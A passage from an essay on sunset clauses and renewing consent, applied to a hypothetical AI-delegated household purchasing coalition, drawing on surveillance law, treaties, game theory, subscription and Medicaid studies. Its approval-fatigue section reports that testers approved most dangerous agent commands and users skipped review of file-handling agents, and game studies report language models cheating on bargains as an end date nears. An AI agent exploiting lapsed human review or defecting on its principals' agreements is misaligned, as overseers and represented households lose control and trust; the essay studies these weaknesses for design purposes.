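*The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a study by the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, finds that the gains from sunset laws vary considerably between states in size and durability. It concludes that the laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice rather than a habit. The futures regulator's history is consistent with this, since Congress showed in 1978 that even harsh criticism would not end the agency.

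### A surveillance power with an expiry date

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows more clearly what deadlines can do, because all three outcomes have occurred under this one law. The section lets US intelligence agencies, with help from American companies, collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who are in touch with those foreigners. For almost two decades, legislators from both parties have tried to require court approval before officials search for an American's messages.

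Congress passed the law in 2008 with an expiry date. The 2012 renewal was routine. The Senate rejected every amendment and approved it 73 to 23. In January 2018 Congress renewed the law again, with a narrow warrant requirement for some FBI criminal investigations. In April 2024 a general warrant requirement failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie, but critics still won tighter rules for FBI searches and a new term of only two years. The changes were modest, but the need to renew the law gave critics a chance to bargain for them.

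The two-year term ran out in April 2026, and Congress extended it twice while it looked for an agreement.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Five-year and 18-month renewals | Failed in the House |
| 17 April | Extension from 20 to 30 April | Passed |
| 29 April | Renewal to April 2029 with new limits on searches | House approved it, 235–191; Senate declined to take it up on 5 June, 47–52 |
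| 30 April | Extension of about six weeks | Passed; House vote 261–111 |
| 11 June | Another short extension | House rejected it, 198–218 |

The deadline made legislators bargain. The House bill of 29 April would have required lawyers' approval before targeted searches of Americans' information, a written justification for each search, and prison sentences for deliberate misuse. It failed in the Senate partly because hardliners in the House had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026).

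An unrelated dispute also contributed to the last failure. According to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), Democrats refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte was President Trump's choice for acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had no known experience in national security. Nineteen Republicans joined nearly all the Democrats in voting against the extension, and the law lapsed on 12 June. Because of the dispute over Pulte, the vote is poor evidence that a majority of the House wanted the surveillance to end.

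The surveillance did not end either, because a special court approves the collection for a year at a time and the law allows it to continue until the latest approval runs out. The court last approved it in March 2026, so the agencies could continue until March 2027. Companies still had to hand over data, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

Before the lapse, officials and industry leaders warned of disruption, and some telecommunications companies indicated that they might stop taking part. In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the number of communications collected had not fallen substantially, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone, which relied on a report in *The Intercept*. Clayton was asking Congress to renew the law, so he had no obvious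 reason to play down the damage. He did warn that companies might refuse to comply if Congress waited too long.

Congress had not restored the law by 4 December, when *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) described the remaining argument. Some supporters wanted to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as one it must pass. More than two dozen advocacy groups objected, as Common Dreams reported in *Coalition Says Don't Renew Spying Power in NDAA*. If Congress renewed the law this way, members might never vote separately on a warrant requirement, and a vote for the defence budget would also be a vote for surveillance.

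Members of Congress also lacked some of the evidence about how officials were using the law. In its March ruling, the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the safeguards Congress had required in 2024. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions. By late October it had done neither, and two senators accused it of seeking renewal while keeping Congress and the public "in the dark". IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* gives the dates. If Congress had renewed the law that month, most members would have done so without reading the court's latest findings.

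The lapse also shows that the formal expiry of a law or agreement matters less than whether the related permissions expire too. If the household coalition's agreement ended on Friday but each delegate held a separate one-year authority to buy through the pool, the coalition could keep buying electricity until those authorities ran out.

### Constitutions that go back to the voters

In 1816, Jefferson proposed a chance to revise the constitution every nineteen or twenty years. Fourteen American states now do something similar, automatically asking their voters at set intervals whether to call a constitutional convention. Alaska asks every 10 years, Michigan every 16 and New York every 20. If voters say no, the constitution stays in force, so this is a scheduled review rather than a sunset clause, but it puts the question to the public without needing the legislature's permission.

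Voters almost always reject the automatic ballot question on whether to hold a state constitutional convention. They last approved one in Rhode Island in 1984. New York's voters rejected one in 2017, as did voters in Alaska, Missouri and New Hampshire in 2022. Michigan's voters did so in 1978, 1994, 2010 and again on 3 November 2026. With 16% of the votes counted that night, 75.6% were against, according to WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026).

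That early figure may differ from the final one. It was higher than the 66.6% who voted no in 2010 (The Arab American News, *Two statewide proposals head to Michigan's November ballot*, 2026). On election night, Michigan Public wrote that support for a convention had grown over the years (*Proposal 1 for constitutional convention fails in Michigan*, 2026). If the final count was close to the early one, support was lower than in 2010.

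Michigan's voters did approve a constitutional convention in April 1961, and it wrote the constitution of 1963. CBS News, in *Michigan voters to decide on state constitutional convention. Here's what that means* (2026), explains that many people used to vote in the election but skip the convention question. A 1960 initiative changed the rule so that only votes on the question itself would decide the result. The number of earlier refusals may therefore reflect how votes were counted as well as what voters wanted.

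These votes force a decision about whether to hold a convention, which is different from approving the constitution. A Michigan voter who disliked the constitution could still have voted no for fear that lobbyists would dominate the 148 delegates, or because the process seemed too expensive. Someone who wanted a single change also didn't need a convention, because the state can amend its constitution one subject at a time. Supporters can reply that a convention is safe because voters must approve whatever it drafts, but in practice the fear of opening up everything at once seems to have been stronger.

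Organised groups encouraged that fear. In Alaska, one group opposed to a convention reported raising more than $4.5 million, according to AP's *Alaska voters reject constitutional convention*. In New York, unions, environmental groups, Planned Parenthood and officials from both main parties urged a no vote, according to Newsday's *Constitutional convention voted down*. Many of these groups wanted to protect something in the existing constitution, though that does not make their arguments wrong. Supporters of change were usually less united.

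CBS News reported in *Michigan voters oppose constitutional convention by nearly 2 to 1* that a poll taken on 1 October 2026 found 26% of likely voters in favour of a convention, but 45% of those aged 18 to 29. Everyone in that age group had been too young to vote on the question in 2010. They could vote on it this time, but the older majority outvoted them. The age gap comes from only one poll, and figures for a single age group are imprecise, but it fits Jefferson's claim that an arrangement may suit the people who made it better than those who inherit it.

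### Treaties with a term

Governments often give treaties a fixed term without necessarily expecting the treaties to end. In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains this as a response to uncertainty. When governments sign, they may not know how the benefits will be divided, and a fixed term lets them find out and then renegotiate. Renegotiation takes time and resources, so governments that are fairly sure of the benefits do better with a permanent agreement. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she tested a similar account on a random sample of international agreements and found support for it.

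If she is right, a treaty's expiry date mainly sets a time for governments to renegotiate. They would probably renew most useful treaties, sometimes on new terms, and a lapse would often mean that negotiations had failed.

#### Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite project that MacAskill offers as a model, fits this description well. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the American company Comsat managed the system and started with about 61% of the votes. The agreements required members to prepare permanent arrangements, with a report due by the start of 1969. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's voting share at 40% and provided for an international body to take over management. The other members had joined on terms that favoured the United States and later obtained better ones.

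Intelsat's interim agreements had no expiry date and stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them. Intelsat is therefore evidence that a promise to renegotiate can improve an agreement, but weaker evidence for automatic expiry. The United States also had a separate reason to compromise, because a global network needed other countries to take part.

#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Some, including Italy and West Germany, had been reluctant to make that promise permanent. The negotiators agreed to hold a conference after 25 years. A majority of the parties would then decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to end it immediately.

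At that conference, in New York in May 1995, the parties made the treaty permanent without a formal vote. More than 100 of the 178 parties, well over the required majority, had already sponsored a proposal to do so. To win the others' support, supporters accepted a stronger system of reviews every five years and a set of disarmament principles, including a goal of completing a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. The conference also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

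The parties took this renewal seriously and used the deadline to win concessions, but they could use it only once. The test ban treaty, completed in 1996, has never entered into force, and the promised Middle East zone still does not exist. States that wanted these promises kept could no longer threaten to withhold renewal. They could complain at the five-yearly reviews, and a dispute over the zone prevented agreement at the 2015 review, but the renewed treaty stayed in force regardless.

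Members of a coalition could trade away its sunset clause in the same way. Suppose the household coalition offered members a $50 rebate and promised better customer service in return for permanent membership. Households that accepted would get the rebate at once, but if the service did not improve, they could no longer refuse to renew.

#### New START

The United States and Russia let a more recent arms treaty, New START, expire on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years and could be extended by up to five more. In February 2021, two days before it would have expired, the two countries agreed to extend it for the full five years and left the limits unchanged. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

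By then the parties had already used the extension the treaty provided. To keep binding limits, they would have had to negotiate a new agreement during the war in Ukraine, which is much harder than renewing an old one. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The lapse is therefore weak evidence that both governments had stopped finding the limits useful. Madison feared this kind of loss if good laws had to be re-enacted.

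#### The North American trade agreement

The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada runs for 16 years, and after six years the three governments must say whether they want another 16. At the first review, on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico were willing to renew, but the United States refused to do so on the existing terms. Its trade representative announced that the agreement "is not renewed", as FreightWaves reported in *USMCA enters uncertain future after U.S. rejects automatic renewal* (2026).

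The USMCA remains in force until 2036, tariffs under it have not changed, and the governments will review it every year until they agree on an extension or it expires. Each country can also withdraw on six months' notice, a separate procedure that the United States has not used (National Law Review, *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews*).

This review produced a definite answer from each government, which many renewals do not. The United States refused to renew, although corn growers and technology companies had asked it to and its trade with Mexico had reached a record 873 billion dollars in 2025. It gave up little by refusing, since it kept every benefit of the agreement for ten more years while it asked for better terms. Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) suggests that Washington could use the annual reviews to demand concessions, for example on digital trade.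 The agreement could still be renewed with amendments, or it could lapse.

The ten years of notice avoid the sudden gap that followed New START. But companies may still put off investments because they can't tell which rules will apply after 2036, which is the kind of problem Madison expected deadlines to cause. If a purchasing coalition copied this design, its members would have plenty of time to find another supplier, and any bloc that threatened not to renew would have plenty of time to bargain.

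### What a renewal rate leaves out

An arrangement can survive its expiry date because people want it, because they never considered the question, or because those who benefit from it control the decision. The renewal rate is therefore not enough to judge a sunset clause, since even a rate of 95% wouldn't show that the people affected are happy with the arrangements.

The earlier calculation of when expiry is worth its cost shows the difficulty. In that example, q was the chance that members would be better off without the coalition, m the chance that such a coalition would win renewal anyway, and f the chance that a useful one would lapse by accident. Over many coalitions, the share that survive is then

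renewal rate = (1 − q) × (1 − f) + q × m

The two cases in the table are invented, with f at 5% in both.

| Coalitions better ended (q) | Chance such a coalition is renewed (m) | Renewal rate | Share of renewals that members would be better off without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 82% | 7% |
| 60% | 73% | 82% | 54% |

An observer cannot tell from the renewal rate alone whether expiry removes most of the coalitions that have stopped being useful or whether most of the renewed coalitions should have ended.

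South Carolina is a rare case in which auditors recorded which bodies they thought should end. Its 117 reviews led to only two closures, so about 98% left the body in place. That rate alone doesn't show how many of the bodies were worth keeping, but the auditors had recommended ending 15 programmes or agencies, and 13 of those survived. If the auditors were always right, m, the share of bodies that should have ended but were renewed, was about 87%. This is an illustration more than a measurement, because the auditors may sometimes have been wrong and the legislature may have had good reasons to disagree. It still shows that a sunset process can renew nearly everything while missing most of the cases it is meant to catch.

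The rules alone can also produce a high renewal rate. In 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty could choose how long to extend it, but not whether to, so renewal was certain before anybody voted. Some other rules let the holder of a power renew it, and then the renewal rate mostly reflects whether the holder wants to keep it.

A low renewal rate does not prove that people decided freely either. Section 702 lapsed during a quarrel over an appointment, and New START expired after its parties had run out of extensions. The household coalition would learn more by comparing the renewal rates of members who gain and members who lose. If households that lose 200 dollars a year renewed as often as those that save 300, the coalition would have reason to doubt that its members were choosing freely, and would need to test how it had obtained their consent.

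## Setting the length of the term

Jefferson argued that laws should expire and used figures on how long people live to calculate when. The same method gives a shorter limit for a coalition, because its members move away as well as die, but it doesn't determine whether the coalition should ask them to reconsent before that limit. That depends on how burdensome it is to ask, how fast the members and their delegates change, and how delegates behave when they know the term is about to end.

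### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson's limit runs from the date of an agreement until most of the people who were adults then have died. He calculated its length from a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gave the ages of 23,994 people at death. He imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at those ages. Its population stays at 617,703, of whom 348,417 are over 21. Half of the adults alive on any given day will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. This is much less than the 34 more years he expected a person of 21 to live, because it covers adults of every age, including many who are already old.

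The number depends on the population. Jefferson himself wanted to correct the tables for climate and occupation, and people who live longer would get a longer term. In the household coalition, where 8% of members leave each year, the share of founders remaining after t years is 0.92ᵗ. It falls to one half when

t = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.92 ≈ 8.3 years

If 20% left each year, half would be gone after 3.1 years.

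Members who signed when they joined have consented for themselves, so the limit matters mainly for inherited memberships. Suppose one newcomer in five inherits a membership without signing anything. After 8.3 years, when half the members are newcomers, about 10% of all members have never consented, and that share can never exceed 20%. A rule that waits until half the founders have gone would protect these members poorly. The coalition could instead ask each of them to sign when they take over, and end the inherited membership if they don't.

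Jefferson also saw how a generation might evade a limit. He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoa and paying no interest for nineteen years, after which France would pay 12⅝% a year for ever. That is almost exactly what a 5% loan would cost each year if the unpaid interest had compounded for nineteen years, so the lenders would lose nothing by waiting and the borrowers would never pay. He thought the next generation would owe nothing. The founders of a coalition could similarly take rebates in the first term and schedule the charges for the second. A term therefore needs a rule about when bills fall due, with an exception for lasting purchases such as the shared battery.

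### How often it is worth asking

Even where a long term is legitimate, a shorter one may serve the members better. The calculation below is an invented illustration of the trade-off, not an established model.

Each renewal costs a principal c dollars in time and attention. If the term lasts T years, that comes to c/T a year. Meanwhile, some members' circumstances change. The share who no longer want membership grows by s a year, from zero at the start of the term to sT at the end, so on average it is sT/2. Each of these members loses d dollars a year until the next renewal lets them out. The average cost per principal is then

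yearly cost = c/T + sdT/2

A short term makes the first part large and a long term makes the second part large. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

best term = √(2c/(sd))

Suppose each renewal costs a household 10 dollars' worth of time, and each year 10% of members stop wanting the coalition and then lose 200 dollars a year by staying. The best term is then √(2 × 10 / (0.10 × 200)), or one year.

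| Term | Cost of renewing, per household per year | Loss from unwanted membership | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $120 | $1 | $121 |
| 6 months | $20 | $5 | $25 |
| 1 year | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| 2 years | $5 | $20 | $25 |
| 5 years | $2 | $50 | $52 |
| 8.3 years | $1 | $83 | $84 |

A coalition doesn't need to find the best term exactly, since a term of six months or two years costs only five dollars more than a term of one year. Because the formula takes a square root, large changes in the inputs also have a modest effect on the best term. Renewal would have to become four times as expensive to double it.

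The calculation assumes that nobody can leave in the middle of a term. If half of the unwilling households left immediately, the best term would rise to about 17 months. It also assumes that everyone who wants to stay remembers to renew. If 5% forgot each time and lost a year's saving of 300 dollars, each renewal would cost about 15 dollars more per household, and the best term would be about 19 months. The calculation leaves out supplier discounts for long contracts, how delegates behave as the term nears its end, and the possibility that people renew without thinking.

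It also treats change as gradual, but a new model behind the delegates might turn hundreds of households against the coalition in a week. A date fixed a year earlier would coincide with such a shift only by luck.

### Calendar, computation and event clocks

The simplest term is a fixed length of calendar time. Anybody can check the end date, households can prepare for it, and the coalition can't easily postpone it. A calendar term also fits the way people's own lives change over time, such as when they move house or install solar panels. But a coalition might do far more in its third year than in its first, and the time between renewals would stay the same.

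As an alternative, MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay that a law could end after a set amount of computation. Suppose a coalition's term ends once it has used five times its first year's computation, and its use doubles every year. It would use one unit in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, so its term would end halfway through the third year. A coalition whose use grew faster would need its members' consent again sooner.

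But computation is a poor measure of how much a coalition has done. More efficient software could make the same number of decisions with half the computation, which would double the time before renewal. A coalition that wanted to delay the vote could also move some of its work to unmetered machines. If computing use grew quickly enough, households might have to decide on renewal every week, even though people don't think faster when their agents do. A term measured in computation would therefore need a minimum length in calendar time.

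A term can also end with an event, such as the replacement of the model that runs the delegates. Some evidence suggests that a new model may cooperate much more or less than the old one. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating but both would do better if neither cheated. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and its successor GPT-5 Mini only 6.3%. Google's models went the other way, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A new version does not always behave differently, since Anthropic's four most capable models in the test all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. These are short games played for points, and developers have since released newer models. Still, a household that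 agreed to be represented by one version could find the next one much less likely to keep its bargains.

Asking members to reconsent after every model update would be excessive. If the coalition's delegates came from five companies that each released four updates a year, it would have to ask 20 times a year. The coalition could instead have the old and new models play the same games, and ask its members only if the results differed by more than an agreed amount. Affonso designed his tests so that others could repeat them on new models.

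Widening a coalition's mandate is another natural occasion to ask members for consent again. If a coalition that buys electricity wants to start buying insurance too, its members' earlier consent doesn't cover insurance. The coalition can ask them about insurance alone, and if they refuse, it continues to buy electricity.

Event clocks depend on somebody deciding whether the event has happened, and a coalition might describe a much wider mandate as a minor update. The drafters may also fail to foresee the event that matters. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this difficulty for long-term agreements in general. The prospect of radical change from advanced AI gives people a reason to make agreements beforehand, but it also makes the agreements harder to write, because nobody knows what the change will involve. A coalition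 could combine the clocks by ending the term after a year or at the first listed event, whichever comes sooner. The term would then end within a year even if the list omitted an important event.

### How members behave as the end approaches

A known end date gives members a reason to prepare for it at one another's expense. In his Forethought essay, for example, Moorhouse fears that great powers might race for a stronger position, and that this might make the original deal fall apart before it expires.

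The race can waste money even when nobody wins it. Suppose the household coalition consists of two blocs of 500 households, which together save 300,000 dollars in a one-year term. As in Heitzig's model, each bloc receives what it could have saved alone plus half of the remainder. Before the renewal, one bloc spends 10,000 dollars preparing a rival contract that would let it save 30,000 dollars more on its own. Its share rises by half of that 30,000, so it gains 5,000 dollars after subtracting what it spent. The other bloc has the same incentive. If both prepare rival contracts, their shares don't change and each has wasted 10,000 dollars.

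That waste comes to 20 dollars per household at every renewal, on top of the 10 dollars of time. Including it in the earlier calculation would lengthen the best term from one year to about 21 months, provided the blocs spent no more to prepare for a longer term. The coalition could discourage the race by fixing the division in advance, so that members decide only whether to continue on the old terms. But a bloc that had become much stronger might then refuse to renew.

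#### Why cooperation can unravel

Cheating is a separate danger. Suppose delegates promise to buy all their electricity through the pool, because the supplier's discount depends on it, but each could gain by secretly accepting a private offer. We can model two such delegates with the payoffs from Affonso's prisoner's dilemma. If both keep the promise, they get 3 points each a month, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, that delegate gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

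When two delegates know the month their coalition will end, both cheat in that month because nobody can punish them afterwards. Each can foresee this, so they also cheat the month before, when keeping a promise would earn no goodwill for the last month. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it implies that two perfectly rational players who know the end date will never cooperate.

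A chance of renewal changes the calculation. A delegate that cheats in the last month gains 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If the coalition is then renewed for 12 months and the other delegate retaliates throughout, the cheat gets 1 point a month instead of 3 and loses 24 points over the new term. With p as the chance of renewal, cheating doesn't pay if

24p ≥ 2, or p ≥ 1/12

A coalition can therefore have a real chance of ending and still deter cheating. The minimum chance of renewal needed to deter cheating is higher if cheating is hard to detect. If the other delegate discovers only half of all cases, it is 1/6. This threshold also rises as terms get shorter, because there is less to lose in the next one. With one-month terms, a delegate that cheats in the last month loses only 2 points in the next term, so renewal would have to be certain. If losses in all later terms count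 too, the threshold is 1/2 for monthly terms and 1/13 for yearly ones.

These calculations don't help with a household that has already decided to leave, since its chance of renewal is zero. The coalition would do better to keep the 500-dollar deposit until the last month's accounts are settled. A long notice period may make matters worse. The North American trade agreement gives its parties ten years between a refusal to renew and the end, and if a coalition copied this, its members would know the end date for all that time.

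#### What people and language models do

People cooperate more than backward induction predicts, but they learn to cheat near the end of a game. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combined data from five earlier experiments, with 340 participants, and reported a new one. Participants gradually learned to cooperate up to a certain round and cheat from then on. Once they had, they started cheating earlier with each game they played, though simulations suggested that cooperation could take a very long time to disappear.

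In the earlier experiments, hardly anyone cooperated even in the first round of two-round games, but in games of eight or ten rounds, first-round cooperation increased with practice. Embrey and colleagues found that this was mainly because cooperation is worth more in a longer game, not because people find it harder to reason backward from a distant end. For a coalition, the number of times members deal with each other during a term may therefore matter more than its length in months.

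Cooperation may also stop declining. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. For several days, the first betrayal came earlier and earlier in the games, but the decline levelled off after about a week. About 40% of the players kept trying to cooperate even when it lowered their scores.

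Language models differ more than theory would suggest. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10% to 20% typically for people. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. A coalition of delegates like Gemini 3 Pro would have trouble mainly in its last month, while a coalition of delegates like GPT-5 Nano would have trouble from the start, however long its term.

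Hiding the end date seems to help agents keep cooperating. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that did not know when the game would end still cooperated around 90% of the time as it reached its fifteenth and last round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared a fixed end with a stated probability of continuing. A 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more under the stated probability, but smaller models behaved the same either way. Even the larger model did not seem to reason back from the end round by round.

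A coalition could randomize the length of its term by giving each month a 1 in 12 chance of triggering a renewal vote. Terms would then last a year on average, and no one could predict which month would be the last. But households couldn't plan for the date, and suppliers would charge more because of the uncertainty.

### Approval fatigue

Security specialists have a reason to prefer very short terms. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should check an agent's authority for each action instead of trusting it broadly from the start. If a person did the checking, the term would shrink to a single action, such as one purchase. Developers of programming agents have tried something close to this and have records of how it affects people's attention.

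Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, used to ask its users before running a command or changing a file. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless.

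An experiment described in the August article is stronger evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

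Independent research also suggests that frequent approval requests weaken review. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session.

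These results don't show that yearly renewal is too frequent, because programmers may face hundreds of requests a day, while a household might renew a coalition once a year. But the number of renewals depends on how many coalitions the household has joined as well as on the term. A household whose delegate had joined 200 coalitions would have about four renewals a week with yearly terms and 46 with monthly ones. At 46 a week, the programmers' experience becomes relevant.

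If attention falls far enough, asking more often leaves more people in coalitions they don't want. Suppose again that 10% of members stop wanting the coalition each year, and that a yearly renewal catches 80% of the unwilling. The unwilling share of the membership rises to 12.5% just before each renewal and drops to 2.5% just after it, for an average of 7.5%. If each monthly renewal instead catches only 5% of the unwilling, the testers' rate after many requests, their share settles at about 16%. Monthly renewals would do better than yearly ones only if each caught more than about 11% of the unwilling, and households would still have to answer twelve times as often.

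Under very long terms, people may also stop paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on decades of automation research to argue that people who rarely need to intervene in a system lose the ability to do so well. A household that hasn't thought about its coalition for eight years may no longer know what electricity costs elsewhere, or what the coalition does with its money.

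Permissions can expire sooner than the consent behind them if software handles the renewals. Each delegate's authority to spend from the pool could expire every day, and the system could renew it automatically while the household's yearly consent lasted. If a household withdrew its consent or let it lapse, the delegate would lose access within a day.

The yearly question could then be about the coalition's plans instead of its individual purchases. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approving whole plans as one way to reduce fatigue. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it offers them, compared with 3% of individual requests. The plans may have had more wrong with them, but the difference suggests that people who approve nearly everything can still say no when they have something to judge.

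## Deciding what silence means

Some households will never answer the renewal question, however rarely the coalition asks it. The default rule determines whether their membership ends or continues. When memberships are individual, a household's silence mainly affects that household, but in a collective vote, where the rules may count an abstention as a no, it can affect everybody.

### Two kinds of mistake

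Suppose 800 of the 1,000 households want to stay and 200 want to leave, and 60% of each group answer. Of the 400 that don't answer, 320 want to stay and 80 want to leave. If silence ends membership, the coalition wrongly drops the 320, and each loses its saving of $300 a year, or $96,000 a year in total. If silence continues membership, the coalition wrongly keeps the 80, and each loses $200 a year, or $16,000 a year in total.

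If households that want to stay and households that want to leave answer at the same rate, raising that rate does not change which rule is cheaper, because both losses shrink in proportion. Ending the membership of silent households would cost less only if more than 60% of households wanted to leave, or if those that wanted to stay were much more likely to answer. For example, if 95% of those that wanted to stay answered but only 60% of those that wanted to leave did, the coalition would wrongly drop 40 households, at a cost of $12,000.

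These totals assume that every mistake lasts a full year, but a dropped household might rejoin sooner, and a household that wants to leave might cancel before the next renewal. Studies of subscriptions and health insurance give some idea of how often people correct such mistakes.

### When silence keeps people in

Most subscriptions continue until the customer cancels, so it is hard to tell satisfied subscribers from forgetful ones. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses card replacements to separate them. When a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen card, the customer usually has to give the new details to each subscription service, so silence that month ends the subscription.

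The researchers used records from a large American card network to follow 635,021 subscriptions to ten services. The bank replaced each subscriber's card 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. In an ordinary month, the share of original subscribers who were still paying fell by 2 percentage points. Around a card replacement, it fell by 8 points a month. Customers' spending on groceries and petrol recovered fully, so they had not simply moved to a different card.

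Einav and colleagues then estimated how much this inertia raised the companies' revenue. In one model, subscribers consider cancelling in only about 18% of months on average, and inertia raised revenue by an average of 87%. In the other, they always pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance, and inertia raised revenue by an average of 120%. The effects varied widely between services. Requiring an active choice every six months would remove nearly half of the extra revenue in either model.

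Some of the people who dropped out when their card changed may have wanted to stay. About 20% of accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back during the 25-month study, though that figure includes ordinary cancellations, so it doesn't measure accidental lapses.

In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) tested the two default rules at a large European newspaper. They randomly assigned trial offers to 1.39 million readers who had reached its paywall between May and August 2018. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or 99 cents. The researchers followed subscriptions until April 2020.

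Readers offered automatic renewal spent more days subscribed for several months after the trials, with increases of 20% to 38% in most of the early months. Much of this extra time was unwanted. A subscriber who would have preferred to cancel had about an 85% chance of not doing so in any given month. In the two weeks after the trial, more than half of the subscribers whom the newspaper renewed automatically did not visit its website.

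But automatic renewal also put people off. Readers offered it were 35% less likely to subscribe during the trial period and 23% less likely to subscribe at any time in the study. The researchers estimate that about 46% of readers were prone to inertia and that more than 90% of those knew it. Only about one reader in 220 ever subscribed, so these effects come from a small part of the sample, and people may be less wary of a coalition that saves them money than of a newspaper that charges 35 euros a month. Still, a coalition might attract more households if it promised that silence would end their membership.

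A coalition could easily miss this effect if it studied only its existing members. Among readers who accepted a trial, those with automatic renewal were far more likely to become paying subscribers. Miller and colleagues found the loss only because they also counted the readers who declined the trial.

The experiment is weaker evidence about people who want to stay but forget to renew. Readers whose trial had ended met the paywall again when they tried to read a restricted article, and the newspaper had emailed them a one-click renewal link. The researchers therefore assume that anyone who wanted to continue did so. But a household whose coalition membership lapses might not notice until its next electricity bill.

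### When silence drops people who want to stay

Health insurance gives better evidence about that mistake, because people who fail to answer lose something valuable. Shepard and Wagner (2025), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, studied a Massachusetts programme that gave free insurance to people on very low incomes. Applicants had to prove they were eligible, then choose one of several free plans. Until 2010 the programme picked a plan for anyone who did not choose. It then stopped doing so, and applicants who did not choose got no insurance.

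New enrolment in this group fell by 33% but did not change among people with slightly higher incomes, for whom the programme had never picked a plan. Enrolment recovered when the state briefly restored the old rule in late 2010 and fell again when the state withdrew it in early 2011. Everyone affected had already applied and could choose a plan by phone, post or online. Shepard and Wagner estimate that a year's cover was worth between $550 and $1,300 to the average person who did not reply.

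The people who did not reply were younger, healthier and poorer than those who did, and according to the researchers' model they valued the insurance 28% less. Their silence was therefore some evidence of what they wanted, but it did not mean the insurance was worthless to them. They also cost less to insure, so the average cost per member was 15% higher without them. If the household coalition sold illness insurance at $500 a year and its silent members were similar, dropping them would raise the price for everyone else to about $575.

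The Massachusetts study concerns people joining a programme for the first time. The largest recent example of renewals is Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. States kept everyone enrolled during the pandemic, then rechecked each person's eligibility from April 2023. Over 25 million people lost their cover, while more than 56 million kept it. According to *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, 69% of those who lost cover lost it for procedural reasons, such as not completing the paperwork in time.

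That is about 17 million people, or roughly one in five of those whose cases the states decided. No one knows how many still qualified. Some probably did not reply because they had found other insurance or knew they earned too much, but KFF warns that many may still have been eligible.

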